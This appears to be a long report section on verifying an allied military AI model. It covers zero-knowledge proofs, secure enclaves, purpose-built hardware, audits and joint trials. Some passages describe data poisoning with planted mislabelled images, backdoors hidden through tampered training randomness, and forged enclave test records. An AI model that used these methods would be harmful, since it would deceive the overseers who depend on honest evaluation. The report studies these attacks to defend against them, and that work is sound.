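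The prototype used an open model and public questions, so neither side had real secrets at stake. In *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies*, Bogdanov (2023) argues for trying this kind of technology between governments. He works for Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops it. His paper proposes two pilots, one for exchanging warnings of cyberattacks and one for joint health statistics, and mentions a project on allied AI funded by the US Office of Naval Research Global. These plans are for pooling data without revealing it, not for testing a finished model, and the paper reports no results.

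### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It needs no trusted chip. It relies mainly on random checks, which can take much less computation than repeating the calculation.

Running a neural network consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the ally claims that multiplying tables A and B gives table C. The navy picks a random list of numbers, r, and checks whether

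A × (B × r) = C × r

Both sides do this arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Multiplying a table by a list takes much less work than multiplying two tables. If C is wrong anywhere, it passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in 2 billion for a prime near 2 billion.

In this simple version, the navy must see all three tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, the ally commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, then answers random checks in a masked form that reveals nothing about either. Steps other than multiplication need other techniques, such as proving that each value appears in an agreed table.

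The arithmetic must also be exact. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the machine and the order of the calculations. Developers of proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers, and the converted version does not always give the same answers as the original.

### Proofs that a model gave an answer

Proofs of inference (the ordinary running of a model) have become much faster to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

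In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that this model has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Also in November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that proves longer texts but does not hide the weights.

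| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model reported | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, working in batches | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Time relative to running the model | About 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
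| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The relative times use different baselines, so they do not show which system is more efficient. Solberg's paper also compares the two systems, but he works for the company behind Sable.

At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 1,000 full-length requests in under three hours, after 39 minutes of one-off preparation. The navy would receive about 19 GB of proofs and spend nearly five hours checking them. That is practical for a test, but not for every query from a busy headquarters.

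However, the staff model's work would be too long for either system, since a forty-page report could run to more than 20,000 tokens, longer than either system's longest text. FlashProve also works only with models that, like Maverick, use only part of the network for each token. In its main benchmark, it checks one generated token per request, though it can also check every token of a reply by a looser standard. Solberg points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply, so a summary could lose its last paragraph without failing the check.

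Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. A headquarters that asked for 500 summaries with proofs a day would reach that number in 38 days. Sable therefore suits open models, or an ally that has already agreed to share its weights.

The whole-number versions behave differently from the originals. Sable's version of its largest model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. On two newer models, though, scores on standard tests stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals' scores. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies from Maverick matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. If the ally offers such proofs,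 the navy should test and field the version they cover.

Checking only a random sample of the calculation is much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a whole run of a model with 7 billion weights took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by zkLLM. A single sample may miss a substitution, but repeated queries make detection more likely. Each proof also contains some of the model's weights, which an ally with a classified model would probably refuse to release.

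### Proofs of a test result

Proofs of a model's individual outputs can be combined to support a claim about its score on a dataset. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed packaging such proofs into a certificate that others can check. But if the developer chose the dataset, it could have trained the model to do well on it.

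*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order of steps to prevent this. The auditor first chooses how to score the model and what range of scores to accept. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test texts only after that. The developer runs the committed model and proves the score without revealing the weights. The score can measure accuracy, refusals of harmful requests, or signs that the model has memorised a particular text.

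For a model with 13 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, proving took 131 seconds and checking took less than half a second. But this time covers only the main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately.

The developer has to see the navy's test images to run the model on them. The ally could not alter the committed version 3, but it could tune version 4 to those images. An enclave can keep both the weights and the test images secret, so if both sides trust the chip, it suits the navy's test better.

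### Proofs of training

A proof of training links a model to its data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns a simpler kind of model built from decision trees, defines it clearly. If D is the dataset, M the model and Train the agreed training procedure, the developer proves that it knows a D and an M that match its commitments and satisfy

M = Train(D)

The navy learns nothing else about either.

Training is much harder to prove than inference because it consists of many steps, each of which changes the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also mentions the randomness in most training as a difficulty. Garg and colleagues published the first practical protocols in 2023, but these handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 protocol, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an old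 and fairly small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

Newer systems can prove a step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* says each proof takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. At three minutes a step, ten thousand steps would take about three weeks. An ally might accept that delay for a small adjustment to the staff model, but the proofs would not cover the original training on a vast collection of text. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent studies of AI governance consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the largest models.

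An older and less expensive approach relies on an inspector. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that developers keep a record of training, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. The inspector repeats selected stretches of training to check that each leads from one saved copy to the next, and can also check whether the model did unusually well on particular examples just after it was supposed to have seen them. But the inspector has to read the data. The navy could not do this itself, although a cleared inspector could inside the ally's facilities.

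Proofs can also cover properties of the data. In ZkAudit, described in the *Crypto x AI* survey, the developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data and weights, along with a proof that the answer is correct. The navy could ask whether each class on its list has at least 300 images and receive a yes or no, with proof, without seeing the images.

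*ZKPROV* (2025) addresses the narrower task of linking a model to its dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 800 medical examples, generating the proof took about 1.5 seconds for 32 layers. That is too fast to have retraced the training, so the proof is weaker evidence of how the model was trained on the data.

### Can proofs replace seeing the data?

Suppose the ally solves these problems and proves that the ship-recognition model was trained on Maritime Set 7, that the set contains 300 images of each corvette, and that the model scored 95 per cent on the navy's test. The navy would then seem able to trust the model without seeing the data.

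If the set contained 100 planted images of warships with the mast reflector, labelled as trawlers, every proof would still be valid, because M = Train(D) can hold for a contaminated dataset as well as a clean one. The count of corvettes is a count of labels, so it would include any ferry that an analyst had wrongly labelled a corvette. The navy could ask for a search for reflectors with a proved result, but only if it already suspected them. Somebody has to look at the images and compare them with what is known about the ships.

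Sampling can reduce that work. The ally commits to 100,000 images with a Merkle tree, the navy picks 200 at random, and a cleared inspector views them. The tree proves that the ally has not replaced any of the chosen images. However, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 100 planted images is only:

1 − (0.999)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

Sampling works much better for common faults. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the same 200 images will almost certainly include several mislabelled ones.

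Proofs let the navy keep relying on such an inspection after it ends. If a trusted inspector examines the whole training set once and signs the commitment, the navy can check that later versions of the model came from the same data without sending anyone back. A proof of training would also show that nobody edited the weights afterwards.

A proof of training would not rule out every backdoor. In one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed, the developer trains faithfully on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof should therefore also cover how those numbers are chosen. The ally could commit to one secret number, the navy could reply with another, and training could use a combination of the two, so that neither side controls the result. This would have to happen before training, so it cannot help with a model that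 the ally has already finished.

### Who makes the chip and holds its keys

An enclave's attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. The vendor that makes the chip or runs the cloud service controls the keys behind the attestation's signatures. It could sign a false test record to deceive the navy, and so could anyone who extracted a key from a chip. If the vendor is a company in the supplying state, the navy again depends on the ally, because the ally has laws and influence that it can use over the company.

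Schnabl and colleagues accept that their users must trust the vendor, in their case Amazon. They suggest running the evaluation on chips from several vendors, which makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking each of two chips, the chance of forging both records is 0.25 per cent, but the chance of stealing the secrets from at least one chip is almost 10 per cent. A navy that worries mainly about false results should prefer two chips, while the ally may prefer one.

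Whoever has the machine can also attack it physically. In 2025, a team led by Jesse De Meulemeester published a practical attack that uses memory aliasing, which makes two memory addresses refer to the same physical location. The attacker can then use one address to reach data that the processor is supposed to protect at the other. Schnabl and colleagues list this among several known attacks. Their attestation includes the enclave's software, so users can stop trusting a version with a known weakness, but this helps little if the secrets have already leaked.

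The location of the test therefore matters. If it runs in the ally's data centre, the ally could try to read the navy's images or forge a good score. If it runs in the navy's, the navy could try to extract the weights, and it would have years to do so with a sealed unit on a ship. Scher and Thiergart discuss using a data centre that both sides consider secure. They also suggest having inspectors watch an evaluation run without an enclave. For the navy's test, a locked room guarded by both allies may be enough, since the images and weights would be on the machine for only a few days.

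Scher and Thiergart conclude that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They write that Nvidia did not design its chips' confidential-computing feature to resist advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips have not been tested enough in real-world use to justify confidence in their security. They thought a reliable way to show that the same model runs in testing and in service was one to four years away. It could take longer if current hardware has unfixable flaws.

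The November 2024 paper addressed agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. An ally has less reason to forge a test, and more to lose if the navy finds out. But allies do spy on each other, and either might want the other's sensor data. With an ally, a signed test result from an enclave is useful evidence about which model produced the score. The enclave should not be the only protection for classified weights in a machine that the other side controls.

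### Purpose-built devices

Several researchers have proposed new hardware because of these weaknesses. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a security processor sits beside the AI chip and checks what the chip does. A tamper-resistant case encloses both and disables the chip if someone tries to open it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how states might come to trust such a device.

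Adapting a commercial design would be quickest, but chip companies hurry to release products, and their customers can't easily judge how secure the chips are. An open design reviewed by experts from several countries would be slower but probably safer. Aarne and Petrie still worry about hidden weaknesses, and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend making designers justify every choice, which is easier for software and chip logic than for a tamper-resistant case.

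Rival blocs could instead put two security processors in each device, one from each side, and lock the device if the processors' outputs differ. The navy and its ally are presumably in the same bloc, and neither would want an adversary's processor next to classified weights, so a jointly reviewed open design seems more suitable.

Buyers must also know that the factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart perhaps one device in every 1,000 and examining it closely. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one with a probability of:

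1 − (0.999)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

An attacker might need to compromise only one device to forge one navy's test, and the chance of catching that device would be 0.1 per cent. The navy could buy 20 devices, choose one at random for the test and have experts take apart the other 19. A single bad device would then have only a 5 per cent chance of being chosen. If the attacker had altered all 20, the experts would have 19 chances to notice.

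FlexHEG is still a proposal. Aarne and Petrie expect the first versions to be improvised for particular chips and perhaps not trustworthy enough for use between states. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Agreeing on a design, supervising factories and tracking devices would be harder, and would need an international body that does not yet exist. Two allies could start with a smaller scheme, covering a few dozen devices for testing each other's models.

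## Evaluations by another government or an outside auditor

An ally that refuses to show its training images to the navy may still show them to another government or an outside auditor. A competent examiner with a month to study them can report things that no test or proof would reveal, such as whether the analysts confused two classes of patrol boat. The navy cannot repeat the examination, so it has to know who did the work, what they saw and what they stood to gain from the answer.

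The supplying government is the obvious choice to evaluate the model because its inspectors already have clearance and it presumably tested the model before its own ships used it. However, it tested the model for its own missions, which may differ from the buyer's, and it may want to make the sale, which could bias its evaluation.

The two governments could instead choose an auditor they both accept, such as a specialist company or a third ally's test centre. The auditor would need clearance to see the images, which could rule out many people who know how to evaluate AI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, thinks outside testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. He was promoting his own bill for such reviews, but the shortage of clearances would be at least as serious for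 a classified naval model.

The navy could also send its own cleared staff to the ally's site. They would read the images and records there, take no copies, and send home a report that the ally had checked for secrets. This comes closest to sovereign verification, because the navy's own people make the judgement. Their colleagues at home would still have to rely on their account, and the ally could remove an unfavourable finding by claiming it was secret.

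Some of the legal basis for such postings already exists. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists 11 countries that have bilateral test-and-evaluation agreements with the United States. These agreements allow the Pentagon to assign staff to foreign facilities for cooperative projects, and allow the countries to pay to use each other's test sites. A navy buying from the United States would instead need to post its staff to American facilities, and American export rules such as ITAR might require a licence before they could see technical data.

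### Quality assurance within NATO

Allies have delegated inspections of ordinary equipment for decades. Under a NATO standardisation agreement called STANAG 4107, a country that buys from a factory in another member state can ask that state's government to check the supplier's work. The rules are in a series of documents called Allied Quality Assurance Publications (AQAPs). In outline, the process works like this:

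1. The buyer writes a quality standard into the contract, such as AQAP-2110, which builds on the civilian standard ISO 9001. The contract also gives government inspectors access to the factory.
2. The buyer's quality authority lists the risks that concern it and sends a request to its counterpart in the supplier's country.
3. The counterpart accepts all or part of the request and plans checks aimed at those risks.
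4. Its inspectors watch the work, sample the records and demand corrections.
5. They report to the buyer, which still decides whether to accept the goods.

The ally's datasheet claims that two analysts labelled every image. The navy had no way to check this, but an inspector from the ally's quality authority could do so without showing the navy any images. The inspector could pick 200 images at random and look for two separate entries for each in the labelling log. If all 200 had two entries, the 3/n rule would put the share of images without a second label below about 1.5 per cent. The inspector could also find out who had permission to change the data and whether the developer logged every change.

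The inspector confirms only that the supplier did what the contract required. Even if two analysts labelled every image as required, both may have mislabelled the same patrol boat. A developer can also follow every procedure and still produce a model that fails in ice. NATO's system would therefore help most with detecting tampering and checking records, and very little with assessing how the model performs in the navy's waters.

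### Where Common Criteria recognition stops

Governments also accept each other's security evaluations of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The evaluations follow an international standard, the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 states accept these certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but only some of them issue any.

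The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. They measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a product with a higher level is not necessarily more secure. At EAL2, evaluators work from a basic description of the design and run their own tests. They start reading source code at EAL4, and EAL7 requires formal mathematical methods.

Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. A revised arrangement that year lowered the general limit to EAL2. Members now recognise certificates above that limit, up to EAL4, only if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements that several states have agreed for one type of product. The reform was meant to make results reproducible and comparable across laboratories. A smaller group of European states has recognised higher levels among its members, mainly for smart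 cards and similar devices.

Even below the limit, a member may decline to recognise a certificate if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. Both of the navy's models would probably handle classified information.

States have agreed to accept each other's shallow examinations, but mostly not the deep ones. This is awkward for the navy, which can do a shallow examination itself with a sealed unit and some labelled images but needs outside help with a deep one, above all with reading the training data. The European exception suggests a way forward, since a few states that trust each other have agreed to accept deeper examinations than 30 states could. The navy and its ally could write their own profile for ship-recognition models, with minimum numbers of test images for each condition and an agreed method of checking labels.

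### Certificates for a model that keeps changing

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the developer changes the product, it writes an impact analysis. If the certifying authority agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate, but a major change needs a new evaluation.

This works for a firewall because the developer can point to the lines of code that changed and explain what they do. Retraining can change every weight in a model, and nobody can tell the effect from a list of those changes. The impact analysis would have to be based on the model's behaviour instead. Suppose the navy runs versions 3 and 4 on the same 3,000 images, and 60 answers change. Forty of these correct an old mistake and 20 are new mistakes, so accuracy rises by about 0.7 percentage points. If 12 of the new mistakes are corvettes reported as trawlers,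 the change is major despite the better score.

Stanley-Lockman warns that existing certifications may not account for new behaviour in systems that keep learning. She also points out that testers validate deep-learning systems only for the context in which they test them, so a certificate may not apply in a different context.

NATO's process checks carry over better when the training data changes. If the ally adds 5,000 images, an inspector who has already approved the labelling procedure only needs to sample the new records and confirm that the analysts still follow it. The contract could treat each update as another delivery, with the same right of inspection.

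### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a counterpart to the Common Criteria levels, for audits of companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. A high AAL, like a high EAL, means that the conclusion is reliable, even if the conclusion is that the company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may miss |
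|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The tested system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; sample logs; staff interviews; parts of the training data | The company ran its tests as described, and the model in use is the one examined | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
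| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data and detailed logs; any process or decision | The company is very unlikely to have hidden a serious problem | Tampered monitoring equipment or chips; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, and chips to take apart | Even a determined cheat would probably be caught | Completely new methods of evasion |

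Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. In January 2026 they wrote that early pilots of AAL-1 had taken place and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, though possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. The levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how many faults an auditor finds at each one. Several contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from a larger market for audits.

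An auditor sees only parts of the training data at AAL-2 and all of it at AAL-3. A sample would probably miss a few planted images, so the navy's auditor needs the full data access of AAL-3. It doesn't need the rest of that level, much of which concerns the developer's other models and use of computing power. A sensible compromise would be a few months' audit of one model, in which the auditor can search the whole dataset. The audit would rely on the same assumption as AAL-2, that the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor. That seems reasonable for a trusted ally, but the navy should state the assumption.

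Brundage and colleagues also describe mistakes that an accurate audit can cause, such as assuming that a model's other versions are like the best-known one, which was the one examined. Developers often make special versions for particular customers. If the ally removes some sensitive vessel classes from the export model, the navy will learn little about the version it receives from an excellent report on the ally's own version. The report should therefore include a hash of the weights the auditor examined.

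The auditor should record the staff model's standing instructions, filters and connections to other software as well as the hash of its weights, because its behaviour depends on all of these. An operator can relax a filter without changing the weights, and the hash will still match.

Brundage and colleagues say that audit findings should lapse automatically when one of their assumptions stops being true. They recommend that auditors review matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, examine each major release, and monitor behaviour continuously with automated tools. If the ally updates its model every six weeks, a full AAL-2 audit of each version would cost roughly $9 million a year, and each audit would finish after the next version had arrived. For the ship-recognition model, a yearly inspection of the data and a comparison of answers at each update would be more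 realistic.

One proposal is that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer refuses access without good reason. Even if an ally can justify keeping classified images from the navy, it has a much weaker case for keeping them from an auditor it has cleared.

### Which evaluators have developers let in?

The best-documented arrangements are between American developers and government institutes. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Some of this work starts long before release. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

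Anthropic and AISI have also tried an arrangement in which the evaluator does not see the model and the developer does not see the tests. They used software from the non-profit OpenMined on Nvidia chips with secure enclaves. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials have covered only small systems that were not in production.

A more thorough option is to embed an evaluator with the developer, working on site with continuous access to records and staff. AAL-3 would in effect require this for several years. An inspector on a short visit sees what the developer has prepared, whereas an evaluator who is there all year may hear about a labelling problem while the team is still arguing over it. However, the longer evaluators stay, the more secrets they learn and the more they may come to see things the developer's way. AAL-3 therefore requires someone other than the developer to pay them.

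### Britain's access to American models in 2026

In 2026, Britain learned how secure its evaluators' access to commercial AI models was. The main concern was the models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and no government was deciding whether to field an ally's weapon. The experience is still a good test of delegated evaluation, because Britain is one of America's closest allies and has a well-funded institute.

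In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. AISI tested the model and published its findings, but most of Europe had no access to it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico surveyed officials from eight national cyber-security agencies. Only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. Countries relying on that work would still not have known whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems, because AISI could not say for certain.

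On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the company cut off all its customers to avoid compliance problems. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was refused.

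Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain therefore had its own evaluation of the models, although nobody in Britain could use them.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what TNW's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* calls an 18-day blackout. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the American approach as volatile and damaging to global safety. A navy that plans to post inspectors to an ally's developer should worry about the order's wording, because a ban on all foreign nationals would also exclude those inspectors.

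Meanwhile, a US executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the US government up to 30 days' access to new models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Allies therefore could not read the rules that might determine when their evaluators got a model. Prominent American organisations on the left and right asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

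Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear at release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

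ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which quotes the letter, also reports that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Britain had therefore not lost access to every new American model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, received the older Mythos 5 that month. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

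Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would after all be able to test leading models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. But he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

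In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to require independent checks of developers' safety claims. Parliament could perhaps make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not overrule an American export order. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

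Gottheimer's bill, introduced in the same month, would require developers to give the US National Security Agency access before deployment. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If allied evaluators had to wait for it to finish, they could receive a model two months late, and a developer that updates every few weeks might have replaced it by then.

A navy with a signed contract would be better placed than AISI, which relied on voluntary cooperation, but an export order can override a contract too. The navy should therefore negotiate for things it keeps if access ends, such as the full audit report and the right to go on using the last version it tested in a sealed unit. Otherwise, it could lose any findings held on the ally's computers when it loses access to the model.

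### How much to delegate

Delegating the evaluation can make a deep examination possible when there would otherwise be none. If ten countries want the ally's ship-recognition model, ten AAL-2 audits would cost at least $10 million in total and bring ten groups of foreigners into the ally's classified archive. One shared audit would cost a tenth as much, and the ally is far more likely to agree to it. A small navy may also have no one who can tell a poisoned image from a badly labelled one.

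The price of sharing is that all ten navies inherit the same mistakes. Suppose an evaluator misses 20 per cent of serious faults. Two evaluators working independently would both miss only 4 per cent. If half of each one's misses come from a method they share, such as the same published set of tests, then 10 per cent of faults escape both. Each evaluator misses one in nine of the rest, so together they miss:

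0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11 per cent

A second evaluator is most valuable when it works differently from the first. Stanley-Lockman makes a similar case for testing in an ally's facilities, because predictable performance in an unfamiliar environment is stronger evidence of reliability than domestic tests alone.

An evaluator's national interest can do more damage than gaps in its testing. Suppose one in five models on offer has a serious fault. A strict evaluator passes 95 per cent of the sound models and 10 per cent of the faulty ones, so about 3 per cent of the models it passes are faulty. An evaluator whose government wants the export might, without lying, give half of the faulty models the benefit of the doubt. About 12 per cent of the models it passes would then be faulty.

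Where Article 36 requires a review, the navy must still reach its own decision. The United States also runs its own tests on equipment from allies and partners, through a Pentagon programme that Stanley-Lockman describes called Foreign Comparative Testing. Over 40 years, 280 of the programme's projects led to purchases.

The navy can check an outside evaluator without seeing everything the evaluator saw. If the evaluator's report gives a false-alarm rate for calm, open water, the navy can measure that rate with its own sealed unit and images from similar conditions. A large unexplained gap would be a good reason to doubt the rest of the report, though a close match would not prove that the evaluator searched the training data properly.

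## Joint trials and records from service

An outside evaluator examines a model before the navy uses it. In a joint trial, both allies watch the model run on real ships or aircraft, and records from later service show what it did on ordinary patrols. The ally can agree to the trial and the use of these records without releasing its training images.

### The AUKUS trials

Australia, Britain and the United States have exchanged military AI models in a series of trials under AUKUS, their security partnership.

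| Trial | What the partners shared | What they tried out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, Britain | Models and the data behind them | Finding and tracking vehicles; retraining models in flight | Interoperability |
| Late 2023, Australia (TORVICE) | British and American robotic vehicles | Completing missions under Australian attack | Resilience, a part of safety |
| 2024, United States | Models, data and control of drones | Finding targets and approving a simulated strike | Interoperability |
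| 2025, Britain (Portland Harbour) | Not stated | Recording ships and vehicles with several sensors | Data collection |
| July 2025, Australia | Jointly developed submarine-detection algorithms | Live use on a patrol aircraft | Military usefulness |
| March 2026, Britain | Mission and sensor data | Drones and a shared command hub | Interoperability |
| October 2026, United States | Crewed and uncrewed vessels | Operating together at sea | Interoperability |

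The official accounts give no error rates. The partners may have measured some and kept them secret, since their project agreement covers evaluating the "resilience and dependability" of autonomous systems, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026).

In the 2023 trial, the teams retrained models to recognise new targets while the drones were flying, then sent the updated models to their partners. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) says the partners also shared "the underpinning data", which the navy's ally refuses to do. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) called the trial the first use of jointly developed AI on the coalition's drones for reconnaissance. Neither government reported how often the models were wrong.

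That December, British algorithms processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time, according to the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023). This is closer to the navy's situation, because one state's aircraft ran another state's software. But the announcement doesn't explain what checks the Americans made beforehand.

TORVICE came closest to a safety test. Australian scientists attacked the unarmed vehicles with electronic jamming, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. The vehicles carried out many missions, such as scouting a route, according to the UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) quotes an American official who described "rigorous red teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make the systems fail.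 Neither account gives the number of failed missions. The navy could still use this method by having its own people choose and carry out the attacks on the ally's model.

In a 2024 trial, a British drone found opposing forces, a second drone supplied images to confirm this, and a human "AI officer" approved a simulated strike by an Australian drone. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports that an AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the drones during the trial. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* quotes the Pentagon's Kimberly Sablon as saying the AUKUS partners could now combine any of their datasets, models and platforms. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) said the programme aimed to test and improve how well the three nations' tools work together.

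The Portland Harbour trial would be the most useful for the navy to copy, although it didn't test a finished model. Over five days, about 200 people, including American and Australian participants, recorded visual, infrared and radar data from ships, vehicles and aircraft. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* says the data will help to develop and validate algorithms. If the navy and its ally held a similar event among the navy's islands, they would know the identity of every participating vessel, so the labels would be reliable. The navy should withhold some of its own recordings as a private test set.

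Two months after Britain announced that trial, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried the jointly developed submarine-detection algorithms, which analysed signals from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), the project's Australian lead said the team had tested new versions against each other during an exercise. Such a comparison shows which version is better, but not whether that version is good enough.

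The partners have since worked on exchanging models faster. The 2026 British trial tested an early "AI Toolbox" for training, retraining and sharing them, a minister said in the UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence lists interoperability as a central focus of that trial. In Australian Aviation's *Australian soldiers trial drone-swarming tactics in the UK*, the defence scientist Hing-Wah Kwok says common standards let partners exchange retrained models quickly. The October trial in San Diego examined how the three countries' vessels operate together, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*.

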